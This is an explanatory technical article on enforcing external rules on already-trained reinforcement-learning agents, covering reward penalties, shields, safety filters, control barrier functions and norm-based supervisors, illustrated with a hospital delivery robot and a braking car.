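# Imposing external behavioural constraints on reinforcement-learning agents after training

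## What does it mean to constrain a reinforcement-learning agent from outside?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Researchers have used the method for game playing, robot control and combinatorial optimisation.

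An external constraint is a rule on an agent's behaviour that is specified and enforced by something other than the agent's training objective. The people who train an agent decide what earns reward, but others may later want it to obey rules that its training never covered.

Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot that the manufacturer has trained to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. The quickest route runs along a corridor outside the operating theatres, and the hospital bans the robot from that corridor. The hospital has no access to the manufacturer's training set-up. It wants to add the ban without repeating the training, and to keep the ban in place when the manufacturer ships a better robot next year.

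### The basic vocabulary

The usual mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action, so the description of the situation has to include whatever matters about the past. The model has these parts:

- The state $s_t \in S$ describes the situation at step $t$, for instance the robot's position and load.
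- The action $a_t \in A$ is what the agent does there, such as turning left. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.
- The reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$ is the score for that step.
- The discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1]$ makes a reward $k$ steps away count for only $\gamma^k$ of its face value.
- The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of picking action $a$ in state $s$.
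- The return $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ is the discounted total from step $t$ onwards. Training tries to make its expected value as large as possible.
- The action value $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$ is the return to expect from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every step and gains 50 on delivery, with $\gamma = 1$. From the junction by the pharmacy, the corridor takes 10 steps and the detour takes 16. The corridor is worth $50 - 10 = 40$ and the detour $50 - 16 = 34$, so a policy that picks the action with the highest value always takes the corridor.

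The agent does not know these values at the start. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, estimates them from experience with the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,].$$

After each move, the algorithm adds the reward just received to its current estimate of the best value obtainable from the new state $s'$. It then moves its old estimate towards that sum by a fraction set by the learning rate $\alpha$. If the robot's estimate for the corridor is 30, and one step into the corridor gives a reward of $-1$ and leads to a state with an estimated value of 41, the sum is 40. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate rises to 35.

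The estimates may be stored in a table or in the weights of a neural network. Either way, training adjusts these numbers, which are called parameters. A policy is frozen when learning no longer changes it.

### Four places where a rule can enter

A rule can act on the agent's reward, its observations, the actions that reach the environment, or the policy's parameters. The first three are outside the agent. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that sits between the agent and the environment and lets a human alter any or all of these three signals while treating the agent as a black box. The effect of altering each signal depends heavily on whether the policy is frozen.

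**The reward.** The hospital could subtract a penalty $\lambda$ whenever the robot enters the corridor, making the reward $r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$, where the cost $c$ is 1 for entering the corridor and 0 otherwise. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, interpret $\lambda$ as the price of a violation. The corridor is worth 6 points more than the detour, so a robot that keeps learning will continue to use the corridor if $\lambda$ is below 6 and switch to the detour if it is above 6. The penalty has no effect on a frozen policy, which maps states to actions and uses reward only during training. The same limit applies to the restraining bolt, which De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, define as an attached device that gives the agent extra reward for satisfying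 a logical rule and shows the agent its progress toward satisfying it.

One way to constrain an agent from outside is to change what it observes. A hospital could edit its robot's map so that a wall seems to close a corridor. The policy's parameters stay the same, but the robot may behave differently because its input has changed. *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Spieker, 2021) gives the example of an agent with an inventory, from which an outside model hides items that would be dangerous to use at that moment. The method works only if the policy reacts to the false observation as intended, and a robot that never met a closed corridor in training might behave unpredictably. The paper recommends changing the observation as little as possible, since a large change can lead the agent to a decision that does not suit the real situation.

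**The action.** Here the robot sees the true map and picks the corridor, but a separate component sends it the other way. The policy chooses the proposed action, and the robot carries out the executed action. Such components are called safety filters. A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute in advance from a finite model of the world and a logical specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write that the big advantage of placing a shield after the agent is that it works on a policy that has already stopped learning.

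The check can also come just before the agent chooses an action. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues put a logical reasoner into the control loop of an agent trained to play the arcade game Pac-Man. The reasoner removes the moves that break a norm, and the policy takes the best of what remains. For the hospital's robot, this would remove "corridor" from the options at the junction and leave the detour, worth 34, as the best one. This method needs a little more access than correcting the action afterwards, because the options have to be filtered before the policy chooses. Spieker's version needs access to the network itself, because it multiplies the network's output scores by a mask, so the agent is no longer a black box, although its parameters still do not change.

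The hospital could change the policy's parameters by retraining or fine-tuning the robot until the policy itself avoids the corridor. This replaces the frozen policy with a new one. For a robot hand that turns objects to a target position, *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) reports retraining times of about 28–30 hours per object, and 42 hours for a wineglass. Penalizing drops more heavily would require this retraining and add a hard-to-tune trade-off between grip and how quickly the hand succeeds.

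To constrain a frozen policy, a rule has to act on the policy's observations or its actions. Only control over actions gives the owner direct influence over what happens.

### Frozen policies and agents that keep learning

A hospital robot that no longer learns will propose the same forbidden corridor on its thousandth trip as on its first, so an external filter has to correct it every time. If the robot still learns, each correction becomes part of its experience and may change what it proposes next.

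Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which reaching the goal gives a reward of +1 and entering lava gives −200. When the agent tries to step into lava, the human blocks the move, reports that the agent is still in the same cell, and sends a reward of −200 or lower. The agent becomes less likely to try again. Because it gets no signal that anybody intervened, it can't distinguish the block from a world where the lava square can't be entered and trying to enter it is penalised. This one intervention changes the action, the observation and the reward.

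*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter lets through when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$. An agent learning behind the filter then faces an environment with transitions $P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a))$ and rewards $r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a))$. If the filter does not change over time, this filtered environment is just another MDP, and an ordinary learning algorithm can run in it.

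### What "separable" can mean

Writers on this subject often call agent and constraint separate or modular, and they mean at least three things by it.

The weakest kind of separability is that the learning algorithm stays the same. De Giacomo and colleagues show that an agent with a restraining bolt can learn by standard methods such as Q-learning, and the bolt needs no model of the agent or of the world's dynamics. They call the connection "loose". However, the algorithm's inputs do change, because the agent receives extra rewards and features. A frozen policy has this kind of separability trivially, since no learning takes place.

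A stronger claim is that the agent needs no information about the constraint. This is not true of a restraining bolt, because without the added features the agent could not act differently at different stages of satisfying the rule. It is true of a shield placed after the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues state explicitly that the agent observes the ordinary state of the environment and never the state of the shield. Whether such an agent performs well is a separate question. Oh and colleagues write of a "complete separation" between safety and performance, meaning that a policy trained behind a suitable filter eventually achieves as high a return as the best policy that obeys the rule. Their theorem concerns policies that are optimal in the filtered environment, so it does not apply to the hospital's robot, which learned with the corridor open.

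To an owner, the most important meaning of constraining an agent from outside is replaceability, which includes being able to change the rule while keeping the agent. Neufeld and colleagues object to training ethical values into a policy because a small change in the values would mean retraining from scratch. An article by researchers on the website AIhub reports that normative restraining bolts, which attach penalties to norm violations, also require retraining when someone updates the norms.

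The other direction is to keep the rule and change the agent. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) describes safety filters as a modular interface that engineers can pair with an arbitrary policy. That is plausible for a filter derived from a model of the robot and its surroundings, because neither depends on the policy. It is less clear for learned filters. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, the filter trains on top of one frozen task policy, takes that policy's proposed action as an input, and learns to deviate from it as little as possible. The task policy can stay the same when the filter is replaced, but a new task policy might well need a new filter.

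### Rules that must never be broken, and budgets

The hospital's ban could itself mean two things. It might mean that the robot must never enter the corridor, or that it should enter rarely. Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning works with the second reading, in the form of the constrained Markov decision process. This is an MDP with an additional cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ on the expected total:

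$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Suppose the constraint counts entries into the corridor and limits them to an average of 0.1 per trip. The best policy now takes the corridor at random on one trip in ten, for an expected return of $0.1 \times 40 + 0.9 \times 34 = 34.6$. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under such constraints may have to be random to use up its allowance exactly. This limit corresponds to a penalty of 6 per entry, which makes the corridor and the detour worth the same. A mixture of the two can be optimal only at that penalty.

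Some requirements are cumulative. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose total energy use before it reaches a charger must stay below what the battery holds. Limiting only the average energy use is a weak constraint, since a car that meets it can still run out of charge on a cold day. A stricter constraint limits the probability that the total exceeds the battery's charge.

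A limit on expected violations also doesn't restrict when they happen. Suppose one trip in ten starts late, and the robot takes the corridor on all of those trips and on no others. The robot stays within the limit overall, but it is certain to commit a violation whenever a trip starts late. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses this by requiring the limit to hold separately after each history that can occur.

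A hard rule removes the allowance. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a version of the constrained process in which the cost must stay within its limit at every step. A robot's motor torque needs this kind of limit because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. Oh and colleagues require that the probability of never entering a failure state, starting from a safe state, be exactly 1. They treat this as the limiting case of the constrained process in which the budget is zero. Under this rule, the delivery robot must take the detour on every trip, which gives a return of 34.

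Whether a constraint is an expected budget or a hard rule affects where it can be imposed. An expected budget applies to the average over many runs, so compliance cannot be checked from a single proposed action. It is usually met by training the policy on the penalised reward $r_\lambda$, raising $\lambda$ while violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. This builds the constraint into the training objective and the policy's parameters, so it is no longer external in the sense used here. A budget can still be enforced externally. For example, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining budget into a cost threshold for the next action, which a component outside the policy can check.

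Such a component is better suited to hard rules. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that engineers often enforce these rules with external mechanisms because hard rules are difficult to learn. But checking one action at a time is not always enough. A loaded robot moving at speed has to brake well before the corridor entrance, while it has not yet broken any rule.

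## How can a rule be enforced on a policy that is already fixed?

A fixed policy will not learn to prevent violations by acting sooner, for example by braking earlier, so the component that checks its actions has to account for later violations. It must detect states where the agent has not yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid breaking one, and block every action that could lead to such a state. Engineers can work out these states from the rule and a model of how the environment responds to actions.

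### Computing a shield for a finite world

If the model has finitely many states, a computer can find all of these situations before the agent acts. Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

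The first step is to write the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The operator $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step", where a step lasts one second:

$$G(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100) \;\wedge\; G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big) \;\wedge\; \dots$$

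The third part means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps. A fourth part applies the same restriction to opening. The method covers rules whose violation can always be detected after finitely many steps. It does not cover "The robot must eventually deliver the medicine", because no finite delay proves that the robot will never deliver it.

Software then translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one time step at a time and moves to an error state when the rule is broken. Its state records the past events that the rule depends on. Closing the valve at 50 litres is allowed if it opened ten seconds ago but forbidden if it opened one second ago, so the tank's automaton keeps track of recent switches.

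The third ingredient is an abstract model of the world. It describes how the water level can change and leaves out energy use, which is irrelevant to the rule. The model may be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real tank can do.

The computer combines the automaton and the model into a game with two players, which has 602 states for the tank. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the model permits, and the controller answers with an action. The controller loses if the play ever reaches an error state. To solve the game, the computer starts with the set $W_0$ of all states without an error. It then repeatedly removes the states in which the environment has a move that the controller cannot answer:

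$$W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i : \text{for every observation } l \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_i \,\}.$$

Here $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the next state of the game. The removal stops after finitely many rounds. The remaining states form the winning region $W$, from which the controller can obey the rule forever. In state $g$ after observation $l$, the shield permits exactly the actions $a$ for which $\delta(g,l,a)$ lies in $W$.

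For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Opening it commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws any water, so from 94 litres the tank could reach 100. Closing the valve can similarly lower the level by 3 litres, so when the level is low the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. Both thresholds follow from the rule and the model together, and neither appears in the rule itself.

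Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. Every action it blocks could lead to a breach in some world consistent with the model, whatever the controller did afterwards. This minimum depends on the model. If engineers knew only that the inflow was between 0 and 5 litres per second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve at a much lower level.

The computation took less than a second for the tank and two seconds for a robot in a 9×9 grid with walls and bombs. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider the method applicable only to small discrete state spaces. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the amount of computation depends on the abstract model, which can be far smaller than the agent's world. They shielded an agent that plays the submarine game Seaquest from screen images. The shield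 used only the depth, the oxygen reserve and the number of divers on board, and it made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. A large observation space therefore doesn't in itself prevent shielding, but rules that depend on many interacting quantities at once are difficult to handle.

### Offering a list or correcting the choice

Krasowski and colleagues call it masking when a shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. They divide corrections made after the policy has chosen into replacement, which substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one, and projection, which substitutes the safe action closest to the unsafe one.

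The three methods can give quite different behaviour from the same frozen policy. Suppose the hospital's robot has a policy with some randomness, which at the junction picks the corridor with probability 0.7, the detour with 0.2 and waiting with 0.1. Masking deletes the corridor and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b\ \text{safe}} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for safe } a,$$

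which gives the detour a probability of 2/3 and waiting 1/3. Replacement with "wait" as the fixed substitute gives waiting 0.8 and the detour 0.2, so the robot stands still most of the time. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and it is hard to say whether waiting or the detour is closer to the corridor. It suits continuous actions, such as steering angles or braking forces.

All three methods keep the robot out of the corridor. Masking preserves the policy's preferences among the remaining actions, but the engineers have to check every action, whereas for replacement they need only one safe action. In the basic version of the shield placed after the agent, the substitute is an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead rank its actions, and the shield would execute the highest-ranked safe one. For a policy that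 always takes its top choice, a complete ranking gives the same result as a mask.

A good substitute action can also account for what the shield will do later. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) adds a shield only at deployment, to an agent that already has a finished table of action values. If the table's preferred course is not provably safe for the next $N$ steps, the program copies the part of the table that covers nearby states, simulates moves with the shield in place, updates the copy, and picks the next action from it. The original table does not change. In grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path. The method needs the value table and a simulator, so an owner with only black-box access to the agent cannot use it.

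Shielding a finished policy in this way is fairly uncommon. Krasowski and colleagues tabulate 21 general-purpose methods with hard guarantees and list only one as used at deployment alone. The safety proofs still hold for a frozen policy because they cover any action it might propose. The evidence on task performance is less applicable, since most of it comes from agents that trained with the filter in place.

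### Rules that can only hold with high probability

If every action on a slippery floor carries some risk, the winning region can be empty. Engineers can set a limit on the risk instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that does this by computing shields from a probabilistic model and attaching them to standard reinforcement-learning software. Pranger and Könighofer also extend MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with slippery tiles and moving opponents.

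For each state $s$ and action $a$, the library computes

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p^{\min}_{h-1}(s').$$

Here $p^{\min}_{h-1}(s')$ is the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ within the next $h-1$ steps. The horizon $h$ can be infinite. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a user-set threshold $\delta$. When no action meets the threshold, a shield that gives the agent a list of permitted actions offers the least risky ones. A shield that corrects the agent's choice afterwards replaces it with either a user-defined substitute, such as braking, or the safe action with the highest learned value.

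One of the test worlds has a path beside lava where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.1. In a simplified version where every slip moves the agent one tile towards the lava, a move right beside the lava has a risk of at least 0.1. One tile further away, the agent must slip twice in a row to fall in, so the risk is roughly 0.01. A lower threshold therefore keeps the agent further from the edge. Pranger and Könighofer trained shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, as well as an unshielded agent, and averaged five runs for each. The shielded agents reached high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

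The threshold limits the risk of each decision separately, which is weaker than limiting the risk of the whole run. Suppose an agent walks along the edge for 50 steps, and each step has a 0.01 chance of a fatal slip but leaves a safe way back if the agent doesn't slip. Every step passes a threshold of 0.01, yet the chance of a fatal slip during the walk is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. A hospital that wants a limit per trip would need a stricter threshold for each step, or a record of the risk already taken on that trip.

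If the danger comes from another agent whose behaviour is unknown, the library can treat that agent as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move for the shielded agent. Pranger and Könighofer set $\delta = 0$ for a world with a patrolling adversary, and their shielded agent learned to reach the goal while persistently avoiding capture. The library currently has to list every state of the model explicitly, so it works only for small state spaces. Users with their own environments must also write the model and a function that maps the agent's observations to the model's states.

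### Safe sets in continuous control

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so its possible states can't be checked one by one. Control engineers apply the same idea to regions of states instead. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule against hitting the wall, but no driver could prevent the collision.

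Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, define the relevant region as follows. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of failure states, and let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows when the controller takes action $u$ in state $x$. A set $\Omega$ is controlled-invariant if there is a policy $\pi$ such that

$$f(x, \pi(x)) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega.$$

A controller that follows this policy can therefore stay in the set for ever. If $\Omega$ also contains no failure states, it is a safe set. The largest safe set, $\Omega^*$, contains every state from which a controller can avoid failure for ever. It corresponds to the winning region of the game.

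Finding some safe set is usually easy. A robot that stands still in a static room will never bump into anything, so the set of all collision-free resting positions is safe. Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may not want a robot that does nothing. A useful filter needs a large safe set, since the policy can act freely only inside it.

For a car that can brake at up to 5 m/s², the largest safe set has a simple form. At speed $v$, the car needs $v^2/(2 \cdot 5) = v^2/10$ metres to stop. If $d$ is its distance from the wall, then

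$$\Omega^* = \{(d,v) : d \ge v^2/10\}.$$

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) draws this boundary for the same braking limit. Suppose the car is 14 m from the wall, travelling at 10 m/s, and chooses a new action every 0.5 s. It needs 10 m to stop, so it is in the safe set with 4 m to spare. The policy proposes keeping the same speed. If the filter allowed this, the car would be 9 m from the wall at the next decision and would still need 10 m to stop, so a crash would be certain. The filter therefore has to reject the proposal now.

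The filter then has to choose a correction. A common aim is to change the proposed action as little as possible:

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\hat a} \|\hat a - a^{\text{prop}}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x, \hat a) \in \Omega.$$

This is projection in the sense of Krasowski and colleagues. The car's proposed braking is zero, so the filter looks for the smallest braking $b$ that is enough. After half a second of braking at $b$, the speed is $10 - 0.5b$ and the distance to the wall is $9 + 0.125b$. The car stays in the safe set if

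$$\frac{(10 - 0.5b)^2}{10} \le 9 + 0.125b, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad b^2 - 45b + 40 \le 0.$$

The smallest solution is about 0.91 m/s². The car then has 9.11 m left at about 9.55 m/s and needs nearly all of that distance to stop. It has to brake at almost full force at every step from here on, so choosing the smallest correction now leaves it very little freedom later.

A simpler filter switches to a fallback policy, here full braking, whenever it rejects a proposal. Suppose the policy always proposes to keep the current speed. The filter brakes fully for half a second, slowing the car to 7.5 m/s. It lets the policy hold that speed for half a second, then brakes again until the car stops 25 cm from the wall. Hsu et al. and Hess et al. both describe this jerky behaviour, known as chattering, when a policy keeps proposing actions that would leave the safe set.

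### Three ways to build the filter

For the car, a simple formula gives the safe set. Most machines have no such formula, and the three main kinds of filter differ in how they define the safe set without one. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) describes the trade-off. Reachability analysis finds the largest safe set but scales poorly. Control barrier functions use an explicit set that may be smaller. Predictive filters define the set implicitly, by solving an optimisation problem while the machine runs.

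**Reachability analysis** computes a value for every state. Let $g(x)$ be the margin to failure, such as the distance to the wall, which is negative once failure has occurred. Let $d$ now stand for a disturbance, such as wind or a slope. The computer works backwards in time with

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_{u} \min_{d} V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}$$

until the values settle. The result $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest safe set. For the car without disturbances, $V$ is its distance from the wall minus its stopping distance. This is 4 m at the start and would be −1 m after half a second at constant speed. A filter of this kind lets an action through if the value of the next state stays at or above zero under every disturbance. Otherwise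 it executes the action that maximises the value.

The computation usually runs on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables require $10^{12}$ cells. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Neural network approximations can handle more variables, but they don't automatically keep the guarantee.

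**A control barrier function** is a function $h$ that is positive inside a chosen safe set and zero on its boundary. To stay in the set, the controller could make sure that $h$ never decreases. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is too restrictive, since the safety margin could then never shrink and the car could never approach the wall. The usual condition is

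$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, ever more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero.

For the car, $h$ can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Its rate of change under braking $b$ is $v(b/5 - 1)$. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition becomes $b \ge 5(1 - h/v)$. At 14 m and 10 m/s, where $h = 4$, the car has to brake at 3 m/s² or more. If it approaches at a constant 10 m/s, the filter starts to brake gently 20 m from the wall, well before the last possible moment, which gives smoother behaviour than a switch to full braking.

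The correction also takes little computation. In many machines, the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so the barrier condition is linear in the action. Finding the closest permitted action is then a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in real time. Finding a valid $h$ for a complicated machine is the hard part. Hess and colleagues write that functions designed by hand typically restrict the policy more than necessary. The condition also assumes continuous control, but a real controller acts at intervals. Hsu and colleagues warn that engineers have to make sure the system stays safe between time steps.

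**A predictive filter** searches for a safe plan at every step instead of describing the safe set. The plan must be a sequence of $L$ actions that obeys all constraints and ends in a small region that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. The filter picks a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action, and executes only that first action. If it finds no plan, it continues with the rest of the previous one, which it has already checked. A simpler version, called model predictive shielding, tries only the plan that takes the proposed action and then follows a fixed fallback policy.

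The plan must be long enough for the car to stop. At 10 m/s, stopping takes 2 s, or four steps, so a filter that plans only three steps ahead will find no plan that ends at a standstill, even on an empty road. A filter that plans five steps ahead can approve one more step at constant speed if there is enough room. Longer plans give the policy more freedom but take longer to compute, and the filter has to finish before the next action is due.

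Engineers can also combine these methods. Hsu and colleagues point out that the value function from reachability analysis is a valid control barrier function wherever it is smooth enough. Engineers with enough computing power to calculate it get both the largest safe set and smooth corrections.

### What the guarantees presuppose

All these guarantees rest on the same argument. The system starts in a safe state, and from every safe state the filter finds an action that leads to another safe state. The system therefore never leaves the safe set. The argument holds for any policy, but each part depends on an assumption about the world.

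**The model has to be sound.** It may be simpler than reality, but it must include everything the real system can do. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² while the filter assumes 5, then after the minimal correction of 0.91 m/s², the car brakes as hard as it can and still hits the wall at a little over 4 m/s. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, any behaviour the model rules out counts as a win for the controller, so their proof does not cover what happens when the real system behaves that way.

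Engineers can plan for the worst case instead. If they assume a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, and the filter intervenes earlier on every road, wet or dry. Such caution cannot prevent every collision with other agents, since somebody can drive into a parked car. Krasowski and colleagues report that engineers therefore often weaken the rule to exclude unavoidable collisions caused by others.

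Where no model exists, engineers can try to estimate the safe set from data. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set in which the agent can remain for $N$ steps with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Instead of a model, they need an initial set and advance knowledge of which features of states and actions determine the transitions. Their guarantee covers the calculation for a set chosen beforehand, but not the version that keeps updating the shield from the same data, which they describe as a practical template.

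**The filter has to start from a state in which it can still prevent a violation.** If someone switches it on when the car is 9 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, full braking only reduces the impact speed to about 3 m/s. The same requirement applies when an owner adds a filter to a running machine or tightens the rule during operation.

**The filter needs correct information about the state.** Hess and colleagues assume that the system measures its state perfectly and knows exactly which states are harmful. Alshiekh and colleagues took the oxygen level in Seaquest directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine would need a gauge. If the car's sensor overstates the distance by half a metre, the car will hit the wall at about 2 m/s even though the filter applies its formula correctly. Engineers can subtract the largest possible error from every reading if they know what it is. For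 a rule such as "do not block a patient's way", the sensors would also have to recognise patients.

**Enforcing a rule requires a usable fallback.** Jin and colleagues assume that one is available. A car can fall back on braking, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighter jets that rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The system took over and, without needing a model of the pilot, recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

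Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers have to verify the filter only once, even if they later change the controller, because the two are independent. They add that such a system should increase confidence in safety, but that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

The fallback also has to comply with the rule. If the hospital bans the corridor, closes the detour for cleaning, and forbids the robot to wait at the junction or turn back, every available action violates a restriction. The junction is then outside the winning region, so no shield can guarantee compliance from there.

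## Can an outside supervisor enforce norms that have exceptions and conflicts?

A hospital porter at the blocked junction would check whether one of the restrictions has an exception for urgent medicines, or whether the staff care less about one than about the others. If the porter does walk past the operating theatres, they then have a new duty, such as keeping quiet. Legal and ethical rules often work like this. Logicians call them norms, meaning obligations, prohibitions and permissions that may have conditions and exceptions, and that people can violate.

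### Exceptions, conflicts and duties after a breach

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives an example of a traffic rule with an exception. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. To apply these rules, a computer also needs statements specifying that turning right counts as proceeding and that, for example, moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. These "counts as" statements are called constitutive norms, while obligations, prohibitions and permissions are called regulative norms.

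Norms can also conflict. A parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed, although the law forbids it, so somebody has to decide which norm takes priority. A fixed ranking may not settle every case. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recalls a 1942 Isaac Asimov story about a robot whose duty to obey orders outranks its duty to protect itself. A carelessly given order weakens the duty to obey, and the robot's high price strengthens the duty to protect itself, until the two balance and the robot circles its target endlessly.

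The hardest case for a shield is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when an agent has violated another obligation. In a philosophers' puzzle from 1984, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. An example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) has the same form. An agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet is not full, it ought to place an order.

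Once an agent breaks a rule written in linear temporal logic, the shield's automaton is in an error state, and the specification no longer separates better behaviour from worse. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) explains that a violation means something is obligatory but not the case, and that temporal logic cannot make a further duty depend on that combination. Engineers can work around this for some sets of norms, for example with a method in Neufeld's dissertation, but they usually switch to a different logic.

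### Working out what is forbidden now

Defeasible deontic logic is a logic of obligation in which new information can overturn a conclusion. A theory consists of facts, constitutive rules, regulative rules and a ranking that settles conflicts between rules. Strict rules ($\rightarrow$) hold without exception, while defeasible rules ($\Rightarrow$) hold unless there is contrary information. A defeater ($\rightsquigarrow$) can block a defeasible rule but cannot establish a conclusion, which makes it suitable for permissions.

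The hospital could write its policy on the corridor as four rules, where the subscript $O$ marks a rule about what ought to be:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_1 &: \;\Rightarrow_O \neg\text{corridor} \\
r_2 &: \text{urgent} \rightsquigarrow_O \text{corridor} \\
r_3 &: \text{operation} \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{corridor}, \quad \text{with } r_3 > r_2 \\
r_4 &: \text{corridor} \Rightarrow_O \text{slow}
\end{aligned}
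$$

The robot must normally stay out of the corridor. It may use the corridor for urgent deliveries, but not while an operation is under way. If it is there, it must go slowly.

To derive an obligation, a theorem prover looks for a strict or defeasible rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It then checks every rule that supports the opposite. Each of these must either have a condition that fails or be overridden by a higher-ranked rule that supports the obligation.

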